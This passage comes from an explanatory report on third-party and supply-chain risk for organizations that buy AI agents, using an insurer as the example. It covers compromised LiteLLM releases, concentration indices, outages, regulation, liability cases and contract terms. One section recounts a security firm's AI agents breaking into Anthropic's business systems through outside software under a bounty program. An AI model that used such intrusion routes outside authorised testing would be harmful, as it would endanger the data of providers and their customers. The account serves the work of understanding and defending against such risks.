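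A company could install a corrupted version without choosing LiteLLM, because other AI tools include it and may download the newest release automatically. The insurer's vendor might use such a tool without knowing that it includes LiteLLM. LiteLLM believes the attack began with Trivy, an outside security scanner it used when preparing new releases. Providers of security tools are therefore also part of the supply chain. Customers who ran LiteLLM's official ready-made version were safe because it was locked to specific versions of its components.

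In October 2026, Cathedral, a security startup, said that its AI agents had entered Anthropic's internal business systems. Abdullahi reported in *AI Agents Breached Anthropic's Business Systems in 12 Hours, Report Says* (2026) that the agents took less than 12 hours and got in through software from other companies. Cathedral said it was working under an Anthropic program that pays outsiders for finding weaknesses.

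The fullest account is *前DOGE成员创办的AI初创公司称不到12小时攻破Anthropic内部系统* (凤凰网, 2026), a summary of the *Washington Post*'s reporting by the Chinese news site Ifeng. Anthropic said that Cathedral had tried for several days to break into Anthropic's own software and failed before turning to the business tools. The agents reached meeting notes, salary and job offer details, staff chats about advanced models, and contact details for some customers and partners. They did not reach customers' conversations with Claude or the models themselves. Anthropic's monitoring had flagged some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and the company cut off access the same day.

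Anthropic accused Cathedral of exaggerating the danger and breaking the program's rules. Cathedral replied that it had minimized its access to data. Alex Stamos, a security executive who reviewed Cathedral's report for the *Post*, said the findings were significant and Anthropic could have managed its outside software suppliers better.

If the insurer had asked Anthropic only about the security of its models, Anthropic could have answered accurately without mentioning this route. A vendor's sales or personnel software matters if it holds the insurer's contact details or gives access to other systems, even if it seems unrelated to a claims agent.

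### What component inventories reveal

A software bill of materials lists the components in a product and their versions. An AI bill of materials adds the base models, the data used to train or adapt them, and outside services such as a routing company.

These lists are most useful after someone discovers a problem. The advisory from OSV (2026), a public database of software flaws, identifies the two corrupted versions of LiteLLM. The insurer's vendor could search an up-to-date inventory for them in minutes. Otherwise, it would have to ask its own suppliers while the thieves might already be using its access keys. An inventory can also show that the agent and its checker run on the same base model, or that several of the insurer's products depend on one provider.

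Before the advisory appeared, the corrupted versions would have looked like ordinary new releases in any inventory. The attacker changed only the finished packages, so a reviewer who read LiteLLM's public source code would have found nothing wrong. An inventory is more useful if it records a hash of each installed file, because the vendor can compare those hashes with the ones the developer published. LiteLLM (2026) later checked its last 20 versions and found no sign of tampering, and an outside firm reviewed that work.

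Inventories also go out of date. The Health Sector Coordinating Council's *Third-Party AI Risk and Supply Chain Transparency Guide* (2026) says that many healthcare organizations have incomplete or outdated lists of their vendors, let alone of the vendors' suppliers. A list made once a year would probably miss a package that a vendor installed and removed within a week. A model that runs on a provider's computers is even harder to record, because the provider can update it without telling customers.

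A list of components doesn't show what each one is allowed to do. Anthropic could have had a complete list of its business software without knowing which internal records each program could open. The insurer should ask its vendor for each component's permissions as well as its name.

An inventory also can't show whether two models will make the same mistakes. Kim and colleagues found that Google's text-unicorn and Palmyra X v3, from the company Writer, gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong. The researchers knew of no public link between the two models, so an inventory would probably have listed them as unrelated.

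## Dependence on a few AI providers

An insurer that asks its vendors which components they use may find that several rely on the same model provider. One failure at that provider could stop all of those vendors, even if each had passed its own review. This is concentration risk within one organization. Concentration risk also exists across an economy when many organizations depend on the same supplier, so one failure disrupts all of them.

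Reducing one kind doesn't necessarily reduce the other. Suppose two insurers can choose between two models. If each relies on a different model, an outage stops all the AI work at one insurer and none at the other. If both split their work equally between the models, an outage stops half the work at both. Each insurer is then better protected against losing all its AI work at once, but every outage affects both insurers, and together they depend on each model as much as before.

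### Looking through vendors to models

The Herfindahl index measures concentration by squaring each supplier's share of the work and adding up the results:

*H* = Σ *s*ᵢ²

The Herfindahl–Hirschman index equals 1 if one supplier has the whole market, and 1/*n* if *n* suppliers have equal shares. Competition authorities use it to judge whether a merger would leave a market too concentrated.

Suppose an insurer divides its AI work equally among five vendors. Its concentration index by vendor is 5 × 0.2², or 0.20. It then learns that four of the vendors use the same base model, so its index by model is 0.8² + 0.2², or 0.68. Dividing 1 by the index gives the equivalent number of equal-sized suppliers, which falls from 5 to about 1.5. Measuring exposure to the underlying model instead of the vendor is called look-through. The insurer can do the same for cloud providers. If both models run on the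 same company's cloud, the index by cloud provider is 1.

Squaring the shares makes *H* reflect how much the insurer's daily losses vary. If each model fails on a fraction *p* of days, independently of the others, the insurer loses a fraction *p* of its work on average, however it divides the work. But the variance of the daily loss is *p*(1 − *p*)*H*, so bad days get worse as *H* rises. With *p* at 1%, the insurer would lose 80% of its work on about 1 day in 20 million if its five vendors used separate models, but on 1 day in 100 if four of them shared a model.

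The insurer can estimate the index even if a vendor won't name its model. Suppose three vendors use model A, one uses model B and one refuses to answer. The index is 0.68 if the fifth vendor uses A, 0.52 if it uses B and 0.44 if it uses something else. The insurer should plan for 0.68.

The index gives all work equal weight, so the insurer has to choose what to count. For example, translating old files can wait a week, but paying for emergency accommodation after a fire can't. The index also doesn't measure how easily the insurer could replace each model.

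An investor with equal amounts in five Madoff feeder funds would have had a concentration index of 0.20 by fund and 1 by manager. The funds looked diversified because they could have different owners, auditors and home countries, but all five held the same nonexistent shares. A shared source matters less for AI because each vendor adapts the model it uses, so a weakness in the model might harm only one of them. Most interruptions to a model also end within hours, whereas the investor's money was gone.

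### Outages, price rises and retired models

On October 20, 2025, a fault at Amazon Web Services (AWS), the largest cloud company, disrupted banks, shops and AI products for much of the day. Amazon traced it to an automated system that directs other computers to one of its databases. Morrison Foerster's *UK Announces List of First Critical Third Parties* cites the outage as evidence of how much UK finance depends on a few suppliers. Many of the people affected had no contract with Amazon and may not have known they depended on it.

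A month later, a fault at Cloudflare, which carries traffic between users and websites, interrupted access to both ChatGPT and Claude. The two products run on competing companies' models, so an index by model would not have shown that both depended on Cloudflare.

Price rises are usually less serious. In June 2025, when Google moved its Gemini 2.5 Flash model from preview to general release, it doubled the price of input to 30 cents per million tokens and raised the price of output without extra reasoning from 60 cents to $2.50. An agent that reads 2,000 tokens and writes 500 for each claim would have cost about three times as much to run, but still only a fifth of a cent per claim. Customers who used reasoning mode paid less for output than before. A vendor that sends a model hundreds of requests per claim would be affected more, and might switch to a cheaper model.

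Retirement is the most predictable of these harms, because providers eventually withdraw every model they host. OpenAI offered GPT-4.5 to developers in February 2025, announced its withdrawal in April and switched it off in July. The "preview" label gave developers some warning, but a vendor that built on the model at launch could use it for less than five months, and had three of those months to find and test a replacement.

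### Losing access to a provider

A provider may also refuse to serve a particular vendor. In June 2025 Varun Mohan, then chief executive of the coding tool Windsurf, said Anthropic had cut off nearly all of Windsurf's direct access to several Claude models with less than five days' notice. News outlets had reported that OpenAI was about to buy Windsurf. Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic, said it would be odd to sell Claude to OpenAI, and mentioned a shortage of computing capacity.

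Windsurf still had some access through other companies that host Claude, but not enough for all its users. OpenAI's purchase fell through, another company bought Windsurf in July, and Windsurf regained direct access. Windsurf's customers had done nothing to cause the interruption. An insurer could reduce this risk by requiring its vendor to give notice of a planned sale, though a vendor in secret negotiations may be unable to.

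Governments can cut off access too. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) describes how a dispute over contract terms led the Pentagon to exclude Claude. Anthropic's terms prohibited "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans". Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth demanded in February 2026 that the company accept all lawful uses, and it refused. On March 3 he formally determined that Claude was a supply-chain risk. Three days later, the Pentagon's chief information officer ordered Anthropic's products removed within 180 days.

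Hegseth had acted under two laws, and the courts have so far disagreed about them. Weinger (2026) reported in *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* that a federal judge struck down the blacklisting on August 27, but the ruling covered only one of the two designations. According to Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026), Judge Rita Lin found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its views on AI safety. She also blocked President Trump's government-wide ban and an order barring military contractors from doing any business with the company.

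On September 25 an appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation, two to one. The majority accepted Hegseth's concern that a model with too many restrictions might shut down during a military operation. On October 13 Anthropic asked the full court to reconsider. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, wrote in November that the full court would probably agree to do so, because it had reversed similar rulings in three major cases since 2018.

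The 180 days ran out on September 2, before the appeals court ruled, so customers could not wait for the courts to finish. In Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors*, lawyers at Blank Rome suggest that contractors consider whether to stop using Anthropic's products entirely. To comply, a contractor has to know which of its vendors use Claude, and many vendors don't disclose this. Anthropic says the designation has cost it billions of dollars in business.

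Hegseth objected to depending on a supplier whose limits he couldn't control. Anthropic's customers found that they also depended on the company's relations with the government. Neither risk has much to do with how well Claude works, so testing the model would not have revealed either.

### Providers' finances

A supplier that runs out of money may stop serving its customers. In May 2025 Builder.ai, a London startup that sold AI-assisted app development and was once worth more than $1 billion, announced that it was entering insolvency proceedings after a lender seized most of its cash. Builder.ai was a vendor, and none of the leading model providers has become insolvent.

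However, those providers and the cloud companies behind them are spending enormous sums, partly borrowed. *Financial stability at risk from artificial intelligence* (Taaffe-Maguire, 2026) reported in July that the Bank of England saw AI companies' increasingly complex and opaque debt as a threat to the UK financial system. The Bank also doubted the "scale and timing of future productivity gains" from AI.

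The debt could cause stress if the expected earnings don't arrive, according to Hedgeweek's account of the Bank's report. Outsiders can't see the details of some of the financing, which could make any market disruption harder to deal with.

These are warnings about the financial system, and the Bank did not predict that any particular provider would fail. A provider short of cash would probably raise prices, drop less profitable models or sell itself before shutting down. The warnings still matter to insurers, which invest heavily in corporate bonds. An insurer could lose money on a cloud company's debt in the same month that its AI claims agent becomes more expensive or stops working. Its investment and claims departments may each know about only one of these exposures.

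### One error at many firms

A shared provider can also keep running but give worse answers. In August and September 2025, three faults in how Anthropic ran Claude degraded some of its responses. One fault sent requests to servers configured for a different type of request. In the worst hour, it affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 on Anthropic's own service, but it never affected more than 0.18% of those on Amazon's. Anthropic's routine tests did not catch the problem. Two insurers using the model directly through Anthropic could both have received bad decisions from it in the same week, and neither would have known about the other's.

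Algorithmic monoculture is the use of the same algorithm by many decision-makers. Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan showed in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (2021) that it can make decisions worse overall even when the shared algorithm is more accurate than the people it replaces.

Suppose two companies, choosing in random order, each hire one of the same three applicants, only one of whom is strong. A human reviewer ranks the strong applicant first 60% of the time and last otherwise. A model ranks her first 80% of the time and last otherwise. If the companies use separate human reviewers, whose mistakes are unrelated, one of them hires her 84% of the time (1 − 0.4²). If both use the model, the second company repeats any mistake the first one made, so she is hired only 80% of the time.

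Neither company has a reason to go back to human reviewers. These are its chances of hiring the strong applicant:

| The company uses | The other uses a human reviewer | The other uses the model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A human reviewer | 42% | 36% |
| The model | 56% | 40% |

The model gives each company better odds whatever the other does, so both choose it and end up with 40% when they could have had 42%. Kleinberg and Raghavan proved that, for a broad class of ranking errors, however accurate humans are, some more accurate algorithm leads to this result. But a model that recognized the strong applicant 90% of the time would leave everyone better off, even if both companies used it.

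Applicants may care more about who gets rejected than about the average. If five insurers each wrongly refuse 10% of customers, and their mistakes are unrelated, about 1 customer in 100,000 is refused by all five. If the insurers share a model that makes the decision alone, all five refuse the same 1 in 10, and those customers can't get cover by trying another of the five.

In *Picking on the Same Person* (2022), Bommasani and colleagues divided the rate at which every system failed the same person by the rate expected by chance. If two systems each fail 10% of people, 1% of people would be failed by both by chance. If the actual figure is 4%, the ratio is 4. Systems trained on the same data reliably failed the same people more often than expected by chance. Results for systems built on the same base model were mixed and depended on how developers had adapted it. An insurer therefore can't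 assume that two vendors with a common base model will refuse the same customers.

A later paper, *Ecosystem-level Analysis of Deployed Machine Learning Reveals Homogeneous Outcomes* (Toups and colleagues, 2023), examined commercial services that classify text, images and speech, using 11 datasets. Some inputs were misclassified by every available service, and services that improved over time rarely improved on those inputs. *Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang and colleagues, 2025) found that language models from different companies often gave strikingly similar answers even to open-ended questions.

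*Monoculture in Matching Markets* (Kenny Peng and Nikhil Garg, 2024) also found benefits to monoculture, using a theoretical model of a large market in which applicants choose among offers. A shared algorithm picked weaker applicants overall, as in the hiring example, but it matched more applicants with their first choice. It also reduced the advantage of people who are able to apply to many places, since extra applications don't help much when every firm scores them the same way. Whether monoculture is harmful therefore depends partly on whose outcome one measures. For insurance, being refused everywhere is probably the most important harm, because someone without cover for their home may be unable to get a mortgage.

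### How regulators treat critical suppliers

A single insurer can do little about concentration across an industry. Financial regulators have begun to supervise some of the industry's suppliers directly, as well as the firms that use them.

Under the European Union's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), the three European Supervisory Authorities designated 19 technology suppliers as critical on November 18, 2025. According to ESMA's *The European Supervisory Authorities designate critical ICT third-party providers* (2025), they began with registers in which financial firms list their technology contracts. They then considered how much damage a large failure at each supplier would do, how important its customers are, how much each part of the financial sector relies on it, and how easily customers could replace it, according to Morgan Lewis' *DORA* (2025).

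The authorities can examine a critical supplier's risk management, including its subcontracting procedures, and recommend changes. If the supplier refuses, they can publicize the refusal and, as a last resort, make financial firms suspend or end their use of the service. That threat is weakest against the most important suppliers, because suddenly suspending their services could cause the disruption the law is meant to prevent. *Risk managers question US reach of Dora third-party list* (Clancy and Pielichata, 2026) adds that regulators' control over cloud providers may be limited, even though the list includes some EU subsidiaries.

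The UK has a similar regime. The Treasury designates critical third parties, and the Bank of England and two other regulators oversee them. The first four designations took effect on July 13, 2026, and covered the cloud businesses of Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle. The regulators can require designated firms to run scenario tests, report incidents and submit to outside reviews, according to Compare the Cloud's *The Bank of England Now Oversees Your Cloud Provider*. Wraight (2026) reported in *Treasury designates BlackRock, Bloomberg and three more firms as critical third parties* that the Treasury added BlackRock, Bloomberg, Bottomline, Broadridge and Form3 on November 17.

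Neither the EU's 2025 list nor the UK's list of nine includes a company that mainly develops AI models, such as OpenAI or Anthropic. In January 2026 the UK Parliament's Treasury Committee called for the major AI and cloud providers to be designated by the end of the year, but so far the Treasury has acted only on the cloud providers. Google and Microsoft do sell access to AI models, but oversight covers only specific services, and the FCA's *UK financial regulators to begin overseeing Critical Third Parties announced by Treasury* (2026) says that this oversight is limited to the services' resilience. A regulator could find that a model is always available without checking whether it reads invoices correctly.

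The FCA, one of the three UK regulators, states that firms remain responsible for their own due diligence and contingency planning. Morgan Lewis expects some suppliers to tell customers that official oversight already provides a degree of assurance. An insurer shouldn't give up its own right to information on that basis, because the regulators don't examine how the supplier serves any one customer.

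Better data may be the most useful result of these regimes. Walker (2026), in *Third parties cause third of ICT failures, Dora report shows*, describes the first annual report under DORA, which gives regulators a figure for how often suppliers cause ICT failures. From 2027, UK firms will have to report more about the third parties they rely on, according to Linklaters' *UK designates four tech firms as critical to financial system*. Regulators could use such reports to calculate a look-through index for the whole insurance industry, but only if firms find out which models their vendors use.

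International work is at an earlier stage. In October 2025 the Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates financial authorities around the world, warned that dependence on third parties for AI was particularly difficult to monitor, partly for lack of data (quoted in Insurance Journal's *AI’s Growth Leaves Financial Regulators Struggling to Catch Up*, 2025). In June 2026 it proposed 12 "sound practices" for financial firms that use AI (Financial Stability Board, 2026). One covers third parties, including concentration in the supply chain and business continuity, according to Orrick (2026). DIGIT's *12 Steps to Safer AI Adoption in Financial Services* (2026) reported on the resulting framework in October. The FSB did not intend the practices as an international standard, so they matter mainly if national regulators adopt them.

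### The case for a few large providers

Dependence on a large provider has advantages. A large provider can pay for a security team that works through the night and can search hundreds of millions of transcripts for misbehavior, as Anthropic did. Popular models also get more scrutiny because researchers prefer to test what many people use, and a correction prompted by one customer's complaint can help all the others. However, a large provider is a more attractive target for attackers.

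Vetting fewer providers also takes less time. If a thorough review takes one specialist six weeks, reviewing five providers takes 30 weeks, more than half a working year. An insurer that can't spare the time would review each one less carefully, and it might be safer relying on one provider it understands than on five it has barely examined.

Diversifying can also mean accepting worse suppliers. Suppose the best provider fails on 1% of days, and five providers fail on 2% on average. An insurer that divides its work among the five loses twice as much work over the year, but is much less likely to lose a whole day's work at once. That may be worthwhile if a day without payments would leave customers homeless, but not if the insurer's own adjusters could cope for a day.

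Finance also relies on some concentration to prevent fraud. Madoff's holdings could have been checked with a single question to the Depository Trust Company because its records were not spread across a hundred firms. But a dominant model provider doesn't offer the same advantage, because it keeps records only of its own work and so isn't an independent record keeper.

### What a second supplier can and can't do

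Substitutability is how quickly and cheaply a customer can move its work to another supplier and still get acceptable results. A second contract alone is not enough, and the right backup depends on what goes wrong.

| What goes wrong | Same model from another host | Another provider's model | Own copy of an open-weight model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cloud outage | Helps if the host uses a different cloud | Helps if it runs on a different cloud | Helps if it runs on a different cloud |
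| Price rise | Rarely helps | Helps | Helps, but hardware costs money |
| Retirement of the model | Helps only if the host keeps it longer | Helps | Helps |
| Provider cuts off the vendor | May help, as it partly did for Windsurf | Helps | Helps |
| Government ban on the provider | Doesn't help | Helps | Helps unless the ban covers its developer |
| Provider's insolvency | May help for a time | Helps | Helps |
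| Error in the model | Doesn't help | Helps if it doesn't share the error | Helps if it doesn't share the error |

The last row is the hardest to plan for, because models from different companies often make the same mistakes.

Ordinary software is easier to duplicate than an AI model. Form3, a payments company on the UK list, runs its services on several clouds at once, and a payment should come out the same on any of them. But two AI models can give different answers to the same insurance claim. If each is right on 97% of claims, they could disagree on as many as 6%, or 600 claims a day for an insurer that handles 10,000. An insurer that switched models might refuse a customer's claim for the same damage it had paid a neighbor for the day before.

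The vendor will also have written its instructions around the first model's behavior. The replacement may format its answers differently or ignore a rule that the first model followed. The insurer therefore has to test the backup on old claims before relying on it, and again whenever either model changes, which roughly doubles the cost of testing. It also has to rehearse the switch to find out whether the rest of the system still works.

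A backup provider may be overloaded when many customers switch to it at once. On June 4, 2024, Claude and the AI search engine Perplexity had problems while ChatGPT was down. TechCrunch suggested that they might have been receiving ChatGPT's users but couldn't confirm it. An insurer can reserve backup capacity, but it has to pay every month even if it never switches.

An open-weight model, whose weights anyone can download, gives the insurer the most control. No provider can retire the insurer's copy, change it or raise its price. The best open-weight models are some months behind the best closed ones, which may not matter for sorting invoices but could matter for a disputed liability claim. The strongest open-weight models also come from Chinese companies, which some customers' rules exclude.

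Running an open-weight model takes substantial hardware and skilled staff. Meta's Llama 3 70B has 70 billion weights and needs 140 gigabytes of memory at two bytes per weight, so it doesn't fit on a single 80-gigabyte H100 chip. Kimi K2.5, the model behind Cursor's Composer 2, has about a trillion weights. Even compressed to half a byte each, they need at least seven such chips, not counting the memory needed to process claims. The insurer would also need staff who can run the model and fix its security flaws. It could wait until an emergency to rent the hardware, but it would then be competing for chips with everyone else whose provider had failed.

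## Who remains responsible after delegating

A backup model lets the insurer keep processing claims, but it doesn't help a customer whose claim the agent has already refused by mistake. She will complain to the insurer, because its name is on her policy and she has probably never heard of the vendor.

### Doing the work, answering for it and paying

Delegation separates doing a task from answering for it and from paying when it goes wrong. Here the vendor's agent did the task, but the insurer has to answer for it by explaining the decision to the customer and the regulator and correcting it. Who finally pays depends largely on the insurer's contract with the vendor.

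The insurer's contract with the vendor can shift the work and some of the cost to the vendor. It does little to reduce the insurer's responsibility to the customer and the regulator, because neither of them signed it. It can't cancel the customer's rights under the policy or the regulator's power to fine the insurer.

Even the financial loss shifts only partly to the vendor. Suppose the agent pays for 2,000 repairs that the insurer's policies exclude, at an average of $1,500 each, for a total loss of $3 million. If the insurer pays the vendor $200,000 a year and the contract limits the vendor's liability to one year's fees, the insurer bears $2.8 million of the loss, or 93%. If the vendor is insolvent, the insurer may bear all of it.

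The insurer could itself buy insurance against such losses, but an opinion article in American Banker warns that standard policies leave significant gaps. The article cites a report that US lawsuits related to generative AI grew 978% between 2021 and 2025. Few people used generative AI in 2021, so the percentage is less alarming than it looks.

### When a warning sign creates a duty to ask

Courts dealing with Madoff's fraud had to decide how much suspicion a person can ignore and still claim to have acted in good faith. Irving Picard, the trustee for Madoff's firm, was trying to recover money it had paid out. Under US bankruptcy law, people who received such payments can keep them if they gave something of value in return and acted in good faith.

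Willful blindness is harder for Picard to prove than inquiry notice. Willful blindness means taking deliberate steps to avoid confirming that wrongdoing is highly probable. Inquiry notice requires only knowing facts suspicious enough to make a reasonable person investigate. In *Grede v. Bank of N.Y. Mellon Corp*, a 2016 case about a bank's loans to a failed investment firm, the Seventh Circuit described this as being "suspicious enough to conduct a diligent search for possible dirt".

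In 2014 Judge Jed Rakoff chose willful blindness for the Madoff cases. He reasoned that investors have no inherent duty to investigate their stockbrokers, and that inquiry notice would be "unfair and unworkable". The appeals court disagreed on August 30, 2021, in a case usually known as *Picard v. Citibank*. In the Second Circuit's *In re Bernard L. Madoff Investment Securities LLC* (2021), the judges chose inquiry notice and set out three questions:

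1. What did the recipient actually know?
2. Would those facts have led a reasonable person in the same position to investigate possible fraud?
3. Would a diligent investigation have discovered it?

Under the first question, a recipient who knew of nothing suspicious had no duty to investigate, even if investigating would have been easy. In February 2022, the Supreme Court declined to review the decision, according to the Madoff Trustee.

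Citibank lent money to a feeder fund and received at least $343 million in repayments between 2005 and 2008. Picard alleges that Citi's staff could not verify that Madoff's customers had any assets and found no evidence of his options trades. One managing director, Leon Gross, concluded that "either the returns are not the returns or the strategy is not the strategy". Yet when the staff met Madoff in November 2006, they allegedly asked only for basic information about his firm.

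Citi also allegedly insisted that the feeder fund compensate it for any loss from fraud at Madoff's firm, and turned down another deal that lacked this protection. Lenders often ask for indemnities, so this doesn't prove that Citi suspected fraud. But a buyer that demands protection against one unusual failure will struggle to claim later that it never considered that failure. The Second Circuit did not decide whether Citi had acted in good faith, and sent the case back to the lower court.

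A year later, similar reasoning helped Citibank. It had mistakenly repaid a loan of almost $1 billion owed by the cosmetics company Revlon, and some of the lenders refused to return the money. Loeb & Loeb (2022) describes four red flags that the lenders' managers knew about. Revlon had given no notice of early repayment, was insolvent, and had tried to postpone part of its debt four days earlier. The loan was also trading at 20 to 30 cents on the dollar, so Revlon could have bought it back for far less. The court concluded that a reasonable investor would have asked about the payment and learned of the mistake.

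These cases are only an analogy for AI buyers. They concern who may keep a payment, and a court hearing a dispute about a claims agent would turn to contract law, negligence or insurance regulation instead. The two standards are still a useful way to judge an insurer's conduct:

| What the insurer knows and does | Willful blindness | Inquiry notice |
| --- | --- | --- |
| It has seen nothing unusual and makes no special checks | No | No |
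| Its staff now overturn 20% of appealed refusals, up from 5%, and nobody asks why | Probably not | Probably |
| The vendor's engineer offers proof that the agent skips a page of every policy, and a manager tells her not to send it | Probably | Yes |

An insurer that never counted its overturned refusals would be in the first row instead of the second. Under inquiry notice, a buyer can therefore benefit from collecting no information. Regulators address this by expecting firms to monitor their suppliers before anything looks wrong.

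### What US regulators expect

In June 2023, the Federal Reserve and two other agencies issued guidance on third parties that asked banks to manage a supplier from planning through termination, whatever technology the supplier uses. The guidance doesn't have the force of law. It was still in use in November 2026, when the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, listed it among the main documents on its website.

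Guidance is more detailed for statistical models, such as those that score loan applicants. On April 17, 2026, the same three agencies replaced their 2011 guidance on these models. The Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* has a section on vendors' products. *FED*, a summary by the consultancy iason, says banks remain accountable for validating and monitoring a vendor's model even though they can see little of how it works.

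The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) says the guidance does not cover generative or agentic AI because both are "novel and rapidly evolving". The agencies also expect the guidance to matter mainly to banks with more than $30 billion in assets, and say they will not criticize a bank merely for departing from it. Banks therefore have official advice on validating a credit-scoring model they buy, but have to work out for themselves much of how to validate an agent built on a language model.

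Such agents are still regulated. The law firm Sullivan & Cromwell points out that banks' general duties to manage risk cover these agents, and KPMG notes that supervisors can act if poor management of models leads to illegal or unsafe practices. By June 2026, examiners were asking about AI during routine inspections, according to PYMNTS's *Bank Regulators Probe Industry Use of AI* (2026).

The OCC partly filled the gap on November 4 with *Super Intelligence* (2026), a framework for its examiners. The title is the US government's new term for AI and doesn't imply that a system outperforms people. The OCC suggests judging risk by what could go wrong, how much authority the bank has given the system and how closely people supervise it. A simple program that can start payments may need tighter control than an advanced model that only drafts internal documents. By that measure, an agent that pays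 claims deserves more scrutiny than a chatbot that summarizes them, even if both use the same base model. Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) stresses that the document sets no new expectations for banks.

US insurers answer mainly to state regulators. In December 2023 the regulators' national association published a model bulletin on AI, which many states have since adopted. In it, the association tells insurers to carry out due diligence on outside AI systems and to seek contracts that give them audit rights and require vendors to cooperate with regulators' inquiries.

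### Deployers' duties under the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act divides duties between the provider of an AI system and its deployer, the organization that uses it. The Act defines "provider" more broadly than AI companies usually do, so the vendor of a claims agent would normally count as a provider.

The main duties apply to uses that the Act classes as high-risk, such as hiring and credit scoring. A deployer must follow the provider's instructions, assign competent people to oversee the system and monitor how it works. If the deployer has reason to think the system is dangerous, it must stop using it and tell the provider and the authorities. It must also keep any system logs under its control for at least six months. The provider must supply instructions that describe the system's accuracy and known risks, which give the deployer some of the information it needs to meet these duties.

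A deployer can accidentally take on the provider's duties by putting its own name on a high-risk system, substantially modifying one, or giving another system a new purpose that makes it high-risk.

An agent that settles claims for damaged kitchens would probably not be high-risk, because the only insurance uses the Act lists are risk assessment and pricing in life and health cover. If a city uses AI to decide who qualifies for public housing, that system probably would be high-risk, and the city would also have to assess its effects on people's fundamental rights before using it.

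These duties were due to start on August 2, 2026. The European Commission proposed postponing them in November 2025, and in May 2026 negotiators for the Parliament and the member states provisionally agreed to a delay until December 2, 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit, and until August 2, 2028 for AI built into regulated products, such as medical devices. A buyer should confirm its date in the published law before relying on the delay.

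### Two cases on who is liable

In November 2022 Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had just died, asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares. It replied that customers could apply for the discount up to 90 days after buying a ticket. This was wrong, and another page on the site gave the correct policy. When Moffatt applied for the discount, Air Canada refused.

Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for what its chatbot had said. The Civil Resolution Tribunal in British Columbia understood this to mean that the chatbot was "a separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions", and rejected the argument in February 2024. It found that Air Canada had failed to take reasonable care to ensure its chatbot was accurate, and ordered it to pay about C$650 in damages, plus interest and fees. Air Canada didn't tell the tribunal what kind of chatbot it was, so the decision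 didn't depend on who had built it. The tribunal handles small claims, and its decisions don't bind other courts.

*Mobley v. Workday*, a US case, concerns the vendor's liability. Derek Mobley, who is Black, over 40 and has anxiety and depression, says he applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday's hiring software without success. One rejection arrived at 1:50 a.m., less than an hour after he applied. He sued Workday rather than the employers.

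In July 2024 Judge Rita Lin refused to dismiss the main claims against Workday. She reasoned that Workday could count as the employers' agent, meaning someone legally acting on their behalf, under anti-discrimination laws because they had allegedly given it the job of rejecting some applicants and recommending others. She dismissed a separate claim that Workday was an employment agency. In May 2025 she gave preliminary approval for applicants aged 40 and over to pursue the age discrimination claims together. Neither ruling decided whether the software discriminated, which Workday denies.

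If Mobley's theory succeeds, a vendor's liability will add to the employer's without replacing it. But the theory depends on discrimination laws that cover an employer's agents. A customer whose insurance claim was wrongly refused might have no similar law to use against the vendor.

### Contract terms that bring information or money

Some contract terms entitle the buyer to information about what is happening, and others entitle it to compensation afterward. Small buyers are generally more likely to get information, because a vendor can send the same notice to every customer at little cost. The last column below is a rough guide, since vendors' standard terms differ.

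| Term | What it provides | Main weakness | Can a small buyer get it? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Notice of model changes | Time to test before a new model decides claims | The vendor may not know what its own provider has changed | Usually |
| Audit rights | A direct look at controls and records | They often stop at the vendor | Rarely, though permission to test the agent is realistic |
| Logs | Evidence about a disputed decision | They come from the vendor | Often, if the product can already export them |
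| Incident reporting | Early warning | The deadline starts only when the vendor notices | Usually for data breaches, less often for bad decisions |
| Terms passed down to subcontractors | Some influence over fourth parties | A large model provider may refuse them | Rarely |
| Indemnity | Repayment if someone else sues the buyer | It may exclude wrong decisions | Often for copyright claims, seldom for wrong decisions |
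| Higher liability cap | More compensation | The vendor may be unable to pay | Rarely |

The value of these terms depends on how the contract defines them. A promise to announce "material changes" leaves the vendor to decide what is material. The insurer would do better to list the changes it cares about, such as a new base model, different instructions or an extra tool. It also needs the right to end the contract without a penalty if the new version fails the insurer's tests, because otherwise it could know the service is getting worse and still be bound to it.

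Logs should be kept for as long as customers can dispute a decision. If customers have two years to complain and the vendor deletes its records after six months, the insurer will have to defend older decisions without those records. In Pinsent Masons' *Agentic AI changes supplier due diligence for financial services firms, say experts*, the lawyer Luke Scanlon recommends asking whether the supplier records access to the model, and whether it has a procedure for AI incidents that is separate from its general one for computer failures. A general procedure might never start if the agent refuses valid claims while the servers are running normally.

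An indemnity usually covers claims by outsiders, not the buyer's own losses. If the agent copies a protected text into a letter and the author sues, the vendor might pay. Several large model providers offer their business customers some protection against copyright claims as standard, so a small vendor may be able to pass some of that protection on. The usual indemnity would not cover the $3 million in overpaid repairs, because nobody has sued the insurer. To recover any of that money, the insurer would need a warranty about the agent's performance, and the contract's liability cap would limit the amount.

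Scanlon's colleague Yvonne Dunn suggests automatic stops that disable an agent when its confidence drops too low or it tries something outside its limits. Unlike an indemnity, they act before the money goes out. But an agent can be confident and wrong, so a limit on the size of payments is more dependable than one based on the agent's confidence.

A contract term that provides information also gives the buyer something to act on. An insurer that receives incident reports and doesn't read them would look worse in a later dispute than one that never received them.

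### Whether responsibility should stay with the buyer

The buyer chose the vendor, decided how much authority to give the agent, and keeps the savings. It can also prevent many errors by limiting payments or having staff review refusals. If it could pass on all responsibility, it would have less reason to avoid the cheapest and most careless vendor. The customer would also have to trace her claim through a routing service and a model provider to find out whom to complain to, which even the insurer can't reliably do.

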